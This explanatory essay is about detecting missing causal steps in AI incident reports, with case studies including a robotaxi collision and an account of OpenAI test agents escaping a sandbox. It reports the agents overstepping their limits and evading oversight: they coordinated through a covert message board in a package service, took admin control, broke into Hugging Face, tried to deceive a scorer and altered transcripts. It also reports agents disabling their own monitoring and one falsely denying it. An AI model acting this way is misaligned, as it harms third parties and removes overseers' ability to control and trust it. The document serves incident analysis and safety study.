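# Testing whether an AI incident report has missed causal steps

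## What it means for a causal account to be incomplete

An AI incident report describes how an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Its causal part lists the steps that led to the outcome, so that developers, operators and regulators can prevent a recurrence. Investigators have done this work for much longer in aviation, on railways and in industrial plants, where engineers call it root cause analysis. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Root cause analysis (RCA)* (2015) describes about a dozen techniques for it. In all of these fields, investigators have no list of the true causes to check their own against, and a report with a missing step can read as smoothly as a complete one.

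### Incidents, agents and transcripts

Organisations disagree about what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) counts only harm that has occurred, as does the EU's AI Act when it defines a "serious incident". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harm. The wider definition suits causal analysis better because a near miss also has causes and may share most of them with a later accident. Here, an incident means an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. For example, Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live company database while Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out the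 tool. The deletion occurred during a freeze meant to prevent any change, and the lost data included records on more than 1,200 executives.

An agent, such as Replit's coding tool, is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running commands or browsing. An agent includes more than its model (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). Ordinary program code, known as scaffolding, assembles the text that the model receives at each step, called its context, and passes the model's commands on to the tools. When the context grows too long, the scaffolding may replace the older part with a summary.

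A transcript records an agent's actions during one run, their results and sometimes the agent's written reasoning. For a coding agent, it might list each command with its output. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep a broader activity log with the inputs and outputs of every component, including scaffolding, so that investigators can work out what each component contributed. They also warn that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

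### An invented example

In an invented case, an AI coding agent deletes a company's live customer table. In its first report, the company states that an engineer asked the agent to clear test data, that the agent ran a delete command on the live database, and that the company lost the records.

All three statements are true. The report leaves out three steps:

- A migration, the transfer of data from one database set-up to another, had failed. It left the connection setting, which determines the database that a command reaches, pointing at the live database.
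- The engineer's instruction included the words "test data only". Those words dropped out when the scaffolding summarised the agent's context, and no log recorded the summarising.
- The backup job had been failing for nine days, and its alerts went to an inbox that nobody read.

### Causes, pathways and where to stop

A causal factor, such as the delete command, is an event or condition without which the outcome would not have happened as it did. Investigators identify causal factors by asking whether the outcome would still have happened without the suspected cause, which engineers call the counterfactual test. The words "as it did" cover cases where the outcome would have happened eventually anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives the example of a terminally ill patient who dies of an accidental morphine overdose. Her illness would have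 killed her at another time and in another way, so the overdose still counts as a cause of her death.

Linked causal factors form a causal pathway, which leads from earlier conditions to the outcome. In the invented case, one pathway runs from the failed migration to the wrong setting, then to a delete command that reached the live database, and finally to the loss of the table. An intermediate step is a causal factor between an earlier cause and the outcome, as the wrong setting is between the failed migration and the loss of the table.

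Causal pathways run back a very long way, so every investigation has a rule, stated or not, for when to stop tracing them. The IEC standard requires this stopping rule to be "reasoned and explicit", and it defines a root cause as a causal factor with no predecessor that is relevant for the purpose of the analysis. In practice, the rule is often a matter of convenience. The computer scientist Chris Johnson, in *Causal Analysis*, a chapter of his handbook on incident reporting, describes hospital schemes that take reports only about failures inside one ward or department. An analyst working within such a scheme doesn't trace causes outside that unit. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1991), in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, held that any search for the causes of an accident after the fact depends on a pragmatic stopping rule.

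### Necessary causes and sufficient sets

Several causes can each be necessary for an effect but sufficient only together. *The causal pie model* includes an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in which the lights in a house shine because there is a bulb, a wire, a switch in the "on" position, a power grid and a power source. All five are needed, and together they are enough. Rothman calls each of them a component cause and the whole set a sufficient cause.

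In the example, each of the five factors is fully responsible for the light, so their shares add up to 500 per cent. The total can exceed 100 per cent because responsibility is not a fixed quantity split among causes. A decisive cause therefore leaves as much room for other causes as a minor one. Even if an investigator proves that the agent's command destroyed the table, that does not show how many other factors the loss required.

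Several different sets of causes may produce the same kind of outcome. *Educational note*, a short guide to types of causes in epidemiology, gives the example of heart attacks. In a younger woman the set may include oral contraceptives and smoking, while in an older man both may be absent and other factors present. "Necessary" can therefore have a stronger or a weaker sense. The tuberculosis bacterium is necessary in the stronger sense because, according to *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, it belongs to every set that produces the disease. Smoking is necessary in the weaker sense, only within some of the sets that produce heart attacks. Incident investigators need the weaker sense because they have one event to explain and, as Johnson notes, other failures could have had the same consequences but did not occur this time. A complete report on a deleted table has to cover the set of causes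 at work that day, but not every way a table could be lost.

"Sufficient" also has to be read loosely. In *Causal Explanation* (1986), the philosopher David Lewis gives the example of a car crash involving an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. He writes that together these make the crash inevitable, or highly probable, or at least much more probable than it would otherwise have been. Investigators of AI incidents will often have to settle for one of the two weaker standards, because a language model can respond differently to the same input on different runs. Ezell and colleagues accordingly list the sampling temperature and the random seed, two settings that govern this variation, among the details an investigator needs to reconstruct an incident.

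### How a true account can be incomplete

Lewis holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. If one person blames a car crash on a tyre, another on drink and a third on the driver's upbringing, he argues, they do not contradict one another, because they have picked out different parts of the same history. A true statement about part of an event's history stays true however much it leaves out, so checking each sentence of a report for accuracy does not reveal gaps.

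Lewis also points out that a chain of causes can go back as far as possible and still lack links in the middle. The blind corner and the oncoming car contributed to the crash by causing a swerve. The swerve, the bald tyre and the ice then caused a skid, and the skid and the drink led the driver to brake, which made matters worse. All of this happened in the last second before impact, and Lewis counts it as only a few of the stages. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in accident analysis, met the same problem when he tried to write definitions for an engineering standard. In Ladkin (2012), *Root Cause Analysis*, an "immediate" cause is immediate only relative to the factors the analysts have collected, since someone else might insert another factor between it and the outcome. He saw no way to remove this dependence. He thought a collection of factors must meet certain conditions of coherence to serve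 as an explanation, but he did not know whether his list of conditions was complete.

A report is incomplete in a way that matters when it omits a factor that the listed ones needed in order to produce the outcome, and when knowing that factor would change what people understand or repair. This standard doesn't require the whole causal history, which no report could provide. Lewis's history of the crash, for example, includes the birth of the driver's grandmother and the availability of petrol, neither of which a road safety board would want in a report. A stopping rule can justify going no further back than a certain point, but not a gap in the period the report covers.

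### Four kinds of gap

An event may be missing between two events that the report does list. In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. According to the AI-generated summary in *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, the agent "ignored her commands". Yue's own account, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, includes an extra step. She had told the agent to suggest deletions and not to act until she said so. Her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the context is summarised, and the agent "lost my original instruction". This step affects the repair, because the developer should look at the model if the agent disregarded a rule it still had, but at the scaffolding if the rule had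 dropped out of the context. The lost instruction does not explain everything, since the agent also kept deleting emails while Yue sent it several messages telling it to stop. In the invented case, the loss of the words "test data only" is a gap of this kind.

A standing condition is easier to overlook than an event because nothing happens to draw attention to it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes a rental software company's data loss to an agent that misinterpreted a routine task. The company's founder, Crane, put more weight on existing conditions, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026). The hosting service, Railway, let a single call erase a storage volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the access tokens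 carried broad permissions. Crane had an interest in this emphasis because it shifts attention from his company's choice of agent to a supplier. But the conditions he listed do explain how one mistake could delete the backups too, which the misinterpretation alone does not. In the invented case, the wrong connection setting is a standing condition, and the failed migration is the event that created it.

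A failure of oversight is the absence of something that should have happened. Philosophers dispute whether such absences are causes at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Anna does not water her plant and it dies. David Armstrong would say that only positive factors drive events. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré treat a negative statement as a way of describing the world by contrast, so "she failed to water it" might describe the stroll Anna took instead. Investigators can leave the dispute open, because on either view the plant would have lived if Anna had watered it. The IEC standard also expressly allows that an event "can consist of something not happening". But Anna's neighbours did not water the plant either, so investigators do need some idea of whose job it was.

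In a real case from January 2017, an engineer at the code-hosting company GitLab ran a deletion on the wrong database server, and only about 4.5 GB of around 300 GB survived. GitLab (2017) reported the next day that its regular backups appeared to be producing files of only a few bytes. Vivian Voss writes in a blog post on the outage that the system did send emails about the failed backups, but the receiving end had rejected them for months after an unrelated change to the company's email set-up. Nobody noticed, because successful backups would also have produced no failure emails. Similarly, in the invented case, the failing backup job is a standing condition, and the unread inbox is the failure of oversight that let it last nine days.

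Finally, an account may be missing steps that appear in no record. This gap is in the evidence and can overlap with any of the others, since an event, a condition or a lapse may go unrecorded. Johnson's example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which sent no data during its entry, descent and landing because of design decisions and a tight budget. After it was lost, investigators could neither reconstruct the events accurately nor identify definitive root causes. AI agents may produce the same situation more easily. Sidhu and colleagues caution that current agents' memory systems may not support the tracing that an investigation needs. In the invented case, the summarising of the context left no log, but anyone who looked could have found the connection setting and the unread alerts.

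The IEC standard distinguishes analysis that uses only verifiable facts from analysis that also uses hypotheses about what happened. If a causal step went unrecorded, the first kind will leave it out, while the second can include it but may also include a step that never happened.

### Five views on finding the gaps

There are five main views on how investigators should find such gaps:

- Investigators should check whether the listed causes, taken together, are enough to produce the outcome, and treat any shortfall as a sign of a missing step.
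- They should start from the outcome and search backward through a model of the system, meaning a description of its parts, states and connections, for whatever could have led there.
- They should examine the people, rules and devices meant to keep the system safe, and the instructions and feedback between them, in place of a chain of events, as Nancy Leveson proposes in *Engineering a Safer World*.
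- They should compare the incident with past disasters and look for the steps that those disasters had.
- They should accept that no causal account can be complete, and say where they stopped and why.

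## Two AI incidents whose first accounts left out steps

Later inquiries into two AI incidents found steps that the first public accounts had left out. The incidents were a robotaxi collision in San Francisco in 2023 and a break-in by AI agents at the company Hugging Face in 2026.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her as well. It then moved off again to pull over to the kerb, and dragged her about 20 feet beneath it. In its first public statement, Cruise said that another car had hit the woman and that the robotaxi had braked hard to lessen the impact. It did not mention that the taxi had moved again and dragged her.

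Cruise staff learned of the dragging within hours. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise staff tried to play the full video at those meetings, but poor internet connections disrupted playback at some of them, and nobody from the company mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it heard of the second movement from another government agency, but Cruise disputed this. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

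Federal action took longer. In September 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise because its crash reports had omitted the dragging. Two months later Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Engineers at the consultancy Exponent, who worked alongside the law firm, traced the omitted step, the dragging, to an earlier error. The car's software had wrongly classed the collision as a side impact, and the car was programmed to pull over after one. Anyone who watched the whole video could see the dragging, but it took an engineering analysis to find the misclassification, which was what Cruise had to fix.

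### The first accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next six weeks, the two companies and a team of outside investigators published several accounts of the incident.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came first, on 16 July. An autonomous agent system had entered through the part of the site that processes datasets, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters of servers over a weekend. The company used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It did not know which model was behind the attack, and the disclosure gave no motive. The company guessed that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards broken or a freely downloadable one with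 none, but both guesses were wrong.

Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents ran on its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws, and had turned off safeguards that would normally block hacking. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, but could install software through an internal package service. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to reach the internet and went to Hugging Face for the test's solutions.

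In an update on 28 July, OpenAI identified the package service as Artifactory, made by JFrog, and described the unreleased model as a research prototype never intended for release. OpenAI also reported that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Neither the statement nor its updates mentioned that agents had been messaging each other, or that anything relevant had happened before the test.

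Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, it covered roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, 7,677 of them on 11 July. The timeline added an intermediate step, in which the agents took over a customer's application at the cloud provider Modal and used it as a base. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been mapping out what it could do. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, praised the timeline's detail and noted that OpenAI had yet to explain how its agents left the sandbox.

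Others, including Helen Toner, had already asked for more information. Toner, who directs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, wanted "far more details" so that people could learn from the case (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

### The message board that began in May

OpenAI gave a talk on the incident at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses the video to set out the talk's chronology, which starts two months before the break-in.

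On 7 May OpenAI began a training run for an experimental model. The next day an agent in training, which had no internet access, received a task that depended on online documents. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, a package service, and failed, but found that it could write files there. A few days later another agent, stuck because a file was missing, left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had it. More agents found the notes and started to write their own, using Artifactory as a message board. On 26 May agents reached the internet through Artifactory for the first time.

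On 11 June OpenAI began training a new model designed to be highly persistent. This model would later drive most of the break-in. It also had access to Artifactory and could pick up what earlier agents had left. On 26 June agents took administrator control of the service, and on 4 July their activity overloaded it and caused an outage. OpenAI then deleted the messages, revoked the credentials and closed the flaw that had given the agents control. By 8 July agents had found another way to leave each other notes.

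The talk also explained how OpenAI discovered its own role. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, while investigating an alert from the day before, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so because the intruder had used them. OpenAI had written in its July statement that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the alert, but the alert came six days after the break-in ended, and OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face's help.

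These earlier steps change what needs repair. In the July account, a capable model under test found an unknown flaw, so the obvious remedies are to fix the flaw and strengthen the sandbox. In the May and June steps, agents got around their restrictions for weeks during training, while OpenAI was rewarding them for finishing tasks, and a better sandbox would not change that behavior.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

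On 26 August OpenAI published a long technical report and a shorter companion post. The technical report moved the start back again. Its main narrative begins in May, but a table at the end lists 20 April as the first time agents are known to have written a file of their own to Artifactory.

It also showed that people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem early. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

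After the 4 July outage, another alert led responders to evidence that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. On 5 and 6 July the responders took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed a credential that many agents shared and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. The responders told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the public internet again.

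The fix was incomplete. Artifactory had other flaws, which the agents later found, and nobody had dealt with the messaging. Rebuilding the service erased the notes only as a side effect. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know of the message board, or did not see its significance, when they approved the repairs. Yet the company's own responders had described it on 27 June, and another team had seen it in May. The step was therefore missed in July partly because what colleagues already knew had not been passed on.

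The decision of 27 June is easy to miss even in the fuller accounts. The technical report gives it one paragraph and leaves it out of the table of key events at the end. It is also missing from the timeline in the companion post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and from Willison's chronology of the Black Hat talk. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice.

It is uncertain how much the decision mattered. Stopping the June run would not have prevented the July evaluations, which OpenAI launched separately, but it could have made a difference if it had led to a proper inquiry into the messages before the restart. OpenAI acknowledges in the technical report that some early signals "could have" prompted an earlier response, and in the companion post it writes "should have".

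### Training while the message board existed

Agents running on the main model had trained while both the message board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If an agent got around its restrictions to reach the right answer and the grader did not detect this, training made that behaviour more likely.

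OpenAI reviewed the reasoning recorded in one of the training runs that produced the model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly flat, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with agents on other tasks, rose sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure also increased. OpenAI concluded that this training probably made it more obvious to the agents that they could use Artifactory as a message board.

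That is plausible, but a trend over one training run does not establish it. The July transcripts are also consistent with a fresh discovery. The agent that started the main July board was looking for leaks of useful information when it found that it could leave something behind in the service. It reasoned only hours later that other agents might read messages there. The old notes had been erased, so it had none to copy. It may still have learned in training to look for such openings, because a learned tendency need not show up in its written reasoning as a memory.

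OpenAI had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. In the companion post, OpenAI states that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has assessed this causal claim either. Before making it, OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour, so the claim is weaker evidence of what the monitors available in early July would have caught.

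### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI also gave access to three researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published on the same day as OpenAI's. They studied the message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts, and reconstructed what the agents did between the outbreak of 8 July and the end of the attack.

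They counted about 1,200 agents on the board, which together posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's July statement had sometimes referred to "the model", as though a single system had moved from one network to the next. In the transcripts, agents on separate tasks handed out assignments, shared credentials and passed on their notes when their runs were about to end. One agent found the working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and early the next day it found a way to extract secret information from the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds then switched to the attack. That afternoon a third agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server.

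Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

They also found that a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July, and no one has explained why. The agents that stopped included all eleven that the investigators' analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspected that some outside process had killed the runs but did not know what it was, and OpenAI's report does not explain it either. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. The attack might have gone further if the coordinators had kept running, so an account of what limited the damage is still missing a cause.

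The table lists the main steps in order and the first of these accounts to include each one. The entries for the Black Hat talk follow Willison's chronology.

| Date in 2026 | Step | First account to include it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents first write a file of their own to Artifactory | OpenAI, technical report, 26 August |
| 8 to 13 May | Agents start to leave each other notes | Black Hat talk, 5 August |
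| Late May | An OpenAI team sees the messages and the internet access | OpenAI, technical report, 26 August |
| 11 June | OpenAI begins to train the main model | Black Hat talk, 5 August |
| 26 June | Agents take administrator control of Artifactory | Black Hat talk, 5 August |
| 27 June | Staff look into an alert and advise against stopping the run | OpenAI, technical report, 26 August |
| 4 to 6 July | Artifactory fails, and OpenAI repairs it | Black Hat talk, 5 August |
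| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues, 26 August |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board | Black Hat talk, 5 August |
| 8 to 9 July | Agents get back onto the internet | OpenAI, statement, 21 July |
| 9 July | Agents take over an application at Modal | Hugging Face, timeline, 27 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, disclosure, 16 July |
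| 12 July | Many agents stop at once | Wijk and colleagues, 26 August |
| 13 to 19 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's own systems | Black Hat talk, 5 August |

### Why the agents chose Hugging Face

The accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. In July OpenAI wrote that the agents were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to ExploitGym and had gone to Hugging Face to get the answers. It repeated this explanation in its technical report. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

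The difference depends on how ExploitGym works. An agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one particular flaw in a program. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw cannot be used in the way the task requires. The benchmark's developers did not intend this and, according to the investigators, estimated that it affects roughly 30 to 40 per cent of tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

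Within hours of starting the July board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything. They had read the published ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would also check their transcripts to confirm that they had used the intended flaw. So instead of simply submitting the flags, they looked for a way to deceive the scorer. They hoped Hugging Face held records of earlier runs or other clues to how the scorer worked. Some also tried to alter their own transcripts.

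The check did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had, and the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores. The mistaken belief about the scorer is therefore a step between an impossible task and a break-in at another company, and the July statement omits it.

The evidence on motive is fairly rough. Wijk and colleagues had AI assistants read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The assistants detected interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts and interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. Asked to choose one main motive for each agent, they picked the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and they note that the two motives are often hard to tell apart. An agent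 might look for the record of an earlier run because it contained an answer, or because it showed how the scorer had treated one. The search for Hugging Face credentials began with a case like this on 9 July, when an agent came across a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test.

Even so, the investigators' explanation accounts for why agents kept going after they had their flags, which a search for answers does not. OpenAI partly agrees. In the companion post, it still calls the search for solutions a primary driver, but adds that many agents that had held the correct flag for days went on attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer.

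Each explanation suggests a different fix. If agents were trying to get the answers, keeping solutions off the internet would help. That would have made little difference to agents that could already produce the flags. For them, the more promising changes are to remove impossible tasks, give agents an accepted way to report that a task cannot be done, and explain clearly how the test is scored. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

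### What METR agreed not to examine

OpenAI set the period covered by the outside investigation as 26 June to 13 July, because agents first gained administrator control of Artifactory on the first date and the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on the second. But almost all the transcripts the investigators saw came from 7 July or later, and only one came from before the rebuild of Artifactory.

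The agreement consisted of seven questions, about which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of their actions, their reasoning, whether they hid anything, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. The terms left out:

- the message board's beginnings in May and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how OpenAI could correct it
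- whether the safeguards worked, and how far the security breach extended
- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- how OpenAI investigated the incident and what it planned to change.

METR had itself proposed, in a post on how to investigate such incidents, that outsiders should look at training origins and wider patterns.

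These limits closely match the gaps in the public record. The public has only OpenAI's word for the steps that most affect the company's own responsibility: the warning in May, the advice of 27 June, the partial repair, the restart and the training of the main model. The dates alone do not explain this, since the alert of 27 June fell within the agreed period but was excluded because it concerned the company's response. OpenAI also assured the investigators that they were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. It probably meant steps taken by the agents, since its own technical report places the decision not to stop the run in that period.

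The other terms are also open to objection. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information, and it commented on the emphasis and tone of drafts. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their remit did not include checking its claims. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and they relied on those models for most of the reading.

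Wijk and colleagues say they accepted this because METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They acknowledge that such considerations influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stand by their conclusions on the seven questions. They were free to publish the scope and terms, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

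The arrangement did bring in evidence that would otherwise have stayed inside the company. The investigators planned a single two-day visit, but when they reported that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them far more transcripts. Without that access, outsiders would probably still have only OpenAI's version of the motive. Readers can therefore compare two accounts of the agents' conduct in the week of the attack, but the joint publication on 26 August does not independently confirm anything that happened before that week.

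### Disclosures from September onwards

On 28 July OpenAI wrote that it knew of no other activity by its models as severe or as large in scale as the attack on Hugging Face, but it mentioned a few accounts that agents had entered during other evaluations. More cases came out in the autumn, and by 16 October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

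In one of the June cases, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If the effects were minor, OpenAI's July statement about severity may still hold. But agents were getting past their limits in other settings in the same weeks that the message board was growing. This timing is relevant to whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern, a question that METR's terms excluded.

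The misbehaviour also continued after the repairs. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but had no explanation it considered satisfactory.

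## The view that the listed causes must be enough to produce the outcome

In the Cruise and Hugging Face cases, most of the missing steps became known when someone obtained or released more evidence. Supporters of the sufficiency view think a careful reader can find some gaps sooner, by checking whether the causes a report lists are enough to produce the effect it describes. If they are not, the report lacks at least one cause. Peter Ladkin and Karsten Loer built this check into a method called Why-Because Analysis at Bielefeld University in Germany in the 1990s. Analysts have used it mostly on air and rail accidents.

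### The procedure

Ladkin sets out the method in steps, which come down to these:

1. The analyst lists the facts that may be relevant, going back as far as the stopping rule requires.
2. The analyst decides which event on the list is the accident itself.
3. The analyst looks for the immediate causes of the accident, meaning those with no other listed fact in between, then for the causes of those causes, and so on.
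4. The analyst checks each proposed link with the counterfactual test and draws the results as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect.
5. The analyst checks whether every effect in the graph has enough causes. If one does not, the analyst adds facts and tests again.

An analyst who cannot find a fact the graph needs may add an assumption but must label it as one. Graphs of airline accidents typically contain 30 to 120 factors.

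*An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, a textbook chapter, analyses part of a real accident. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw and hit an earth bank. A pilot and a passenger died. The chapter covers only the deaths and the damage to the aircraft, but explaining them still takes 20 factors and 25 links. Testing every plausible pair would have taken 240 comparisons, so the analyst relies mostly on intuition to choose which pairs to test, then uses short cuts to find what intuition missed.

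One shortcut is to look for factors that have no cause in the graph but obviously should. The first draft showed no cause for the passenger's fractures, although he had been thrown against the cabin interior when the aircraft hit the bank. Another is to compare all the factors that mention the same object. This would have shown that the draft never connected the carbon monoxide in the cabin with the passenger's poisoning. Both shortcuts find missing links between facts already on the list, but not missing facts.

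### The two tests

In the counterfactual test, the analyst supposes that A had not occurred and that everything else had stayed as similar as possible. A is a necessary causal factor of B if B would then not have occurred, but not if B could still have occurred.

The test comes from David Lewis, who wrote "if A had not happened, B would not have happened" as ¬A □→ ¬B. He defined the formula's truth using possible worlds, which are ways things could have gone. It is true if B does not happen in any of the worlds without A that are nearest to the real one. Ladkin and Loer, in *Analysing Aviation Accidents Using WB-Analysis*, count A as a causal factor of B when both happened and this formula is true.

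The sufficiency test applies to all the causes of an effect together. Sanders, in *Why-Because Analysis*, a one-page summary, words it as a question: "Does the effect necessarily occur, if all listed causes are present?" Ladkin's version, which he calls the Causal Completeness Test, runs in the opposite direction. The causes A₁ to Aₙ are enough for B if, had B not occurred, at least one of them would not have occurred either:

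¬B □→ (¬A₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬Aₙ)

The direction of the conditional matters because the more obvious formula, (A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) □→ B, is useless here. All the listed causes did happen, so the nearest world that contains them is the real one, where B also happened. That makes the formula true for any list of facts. Ladkin's version requires the analyst to consider how B could have failed to happen. If the smallest change that prevents B leaves every listed cause in place, the list is incomplete.

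Ladkin and Loer illustrate this view in *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents* with an aircraft that stalls and hits the ground. The stall is a necessary cause of the impact, but it is not enough to produce it, because if the aircraft was at 6,000 feet, the pilots might have recovered. The list of causes must also include the fact that they did not recover in time.

A failed sufficiency test shows that the listed causes of a particular effect are incomplete, but it does not identify what is missing. To find the missing cause, Ladkin and Loer recommend a version of John Stuart Mill's Method of Difference. The analyst works out how the system would have behaved if the effect had not occurred, then looks for the first significant point where the real events differed. A full description of that point should contain the missing cause. Ladkin and Loer concede that this procedure is rather unspecific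 and takes skill.

### Relative completeness and formal proof

Supporters of the method claim only that a graph that passes the tests is "relatively" complete, meaning that it contains enough causes for each effect, given the facts the analyst collected and where the stopping rule ended the search. Because both tests work on small sections of the graph, an analyst can check a large graph piece by piece. Sanders notes that the whole graph passes if every section does.

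Passing this test does not prove that the analyst knew all the relevant facts. According to Ladkin and Loer, every accident report rests on a closed-world assumption that the relevant facts are the ones investigators know plus the ones they know they lack. Logic cannot justify this assumption because, in their example, logic alone cannot rule out that little green men with matches blew up a fuel tank.

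A sufficiency test can show that a cause is missing without identifying it. After an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the flight recorder showed that the aircraft had turned left for 90 seconds, but nobody could explain why. The test would have marked the turn as unexplained. To find the reason, investigators had to decode the memory of an undamaged flight computer from the wreckage, which they did several months later.

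The full method also includes a formal proof. Ladkin and Loer combined Lewis's logic of counterfactuals with Leslie Lamport's Temporal Logic of Actions, a logic for describing how computer systems change over time. They added rules for arguing that an explanation is sufficient. Under one rule, the state and specification of a machine that worked as designed explain an event if the event follows logically from them. The same rule covers people who followed standard procedures correctly.

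In a proof, the analyst has to show that every arrow in the graph is correct and that the causes listed for each effect are enough to produce it. Attempting the proof can reveal that a step that looked obvious in a diagram needs a premise nobody has written down. Engineers have found mistakes in processor designs and communication protocols this way. Such proofs are rare in accident analysis, and RVS, the Bielefeld research group behind the method, acknowledges that most users feel no need for them.

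### The Chicago DC-10 accident

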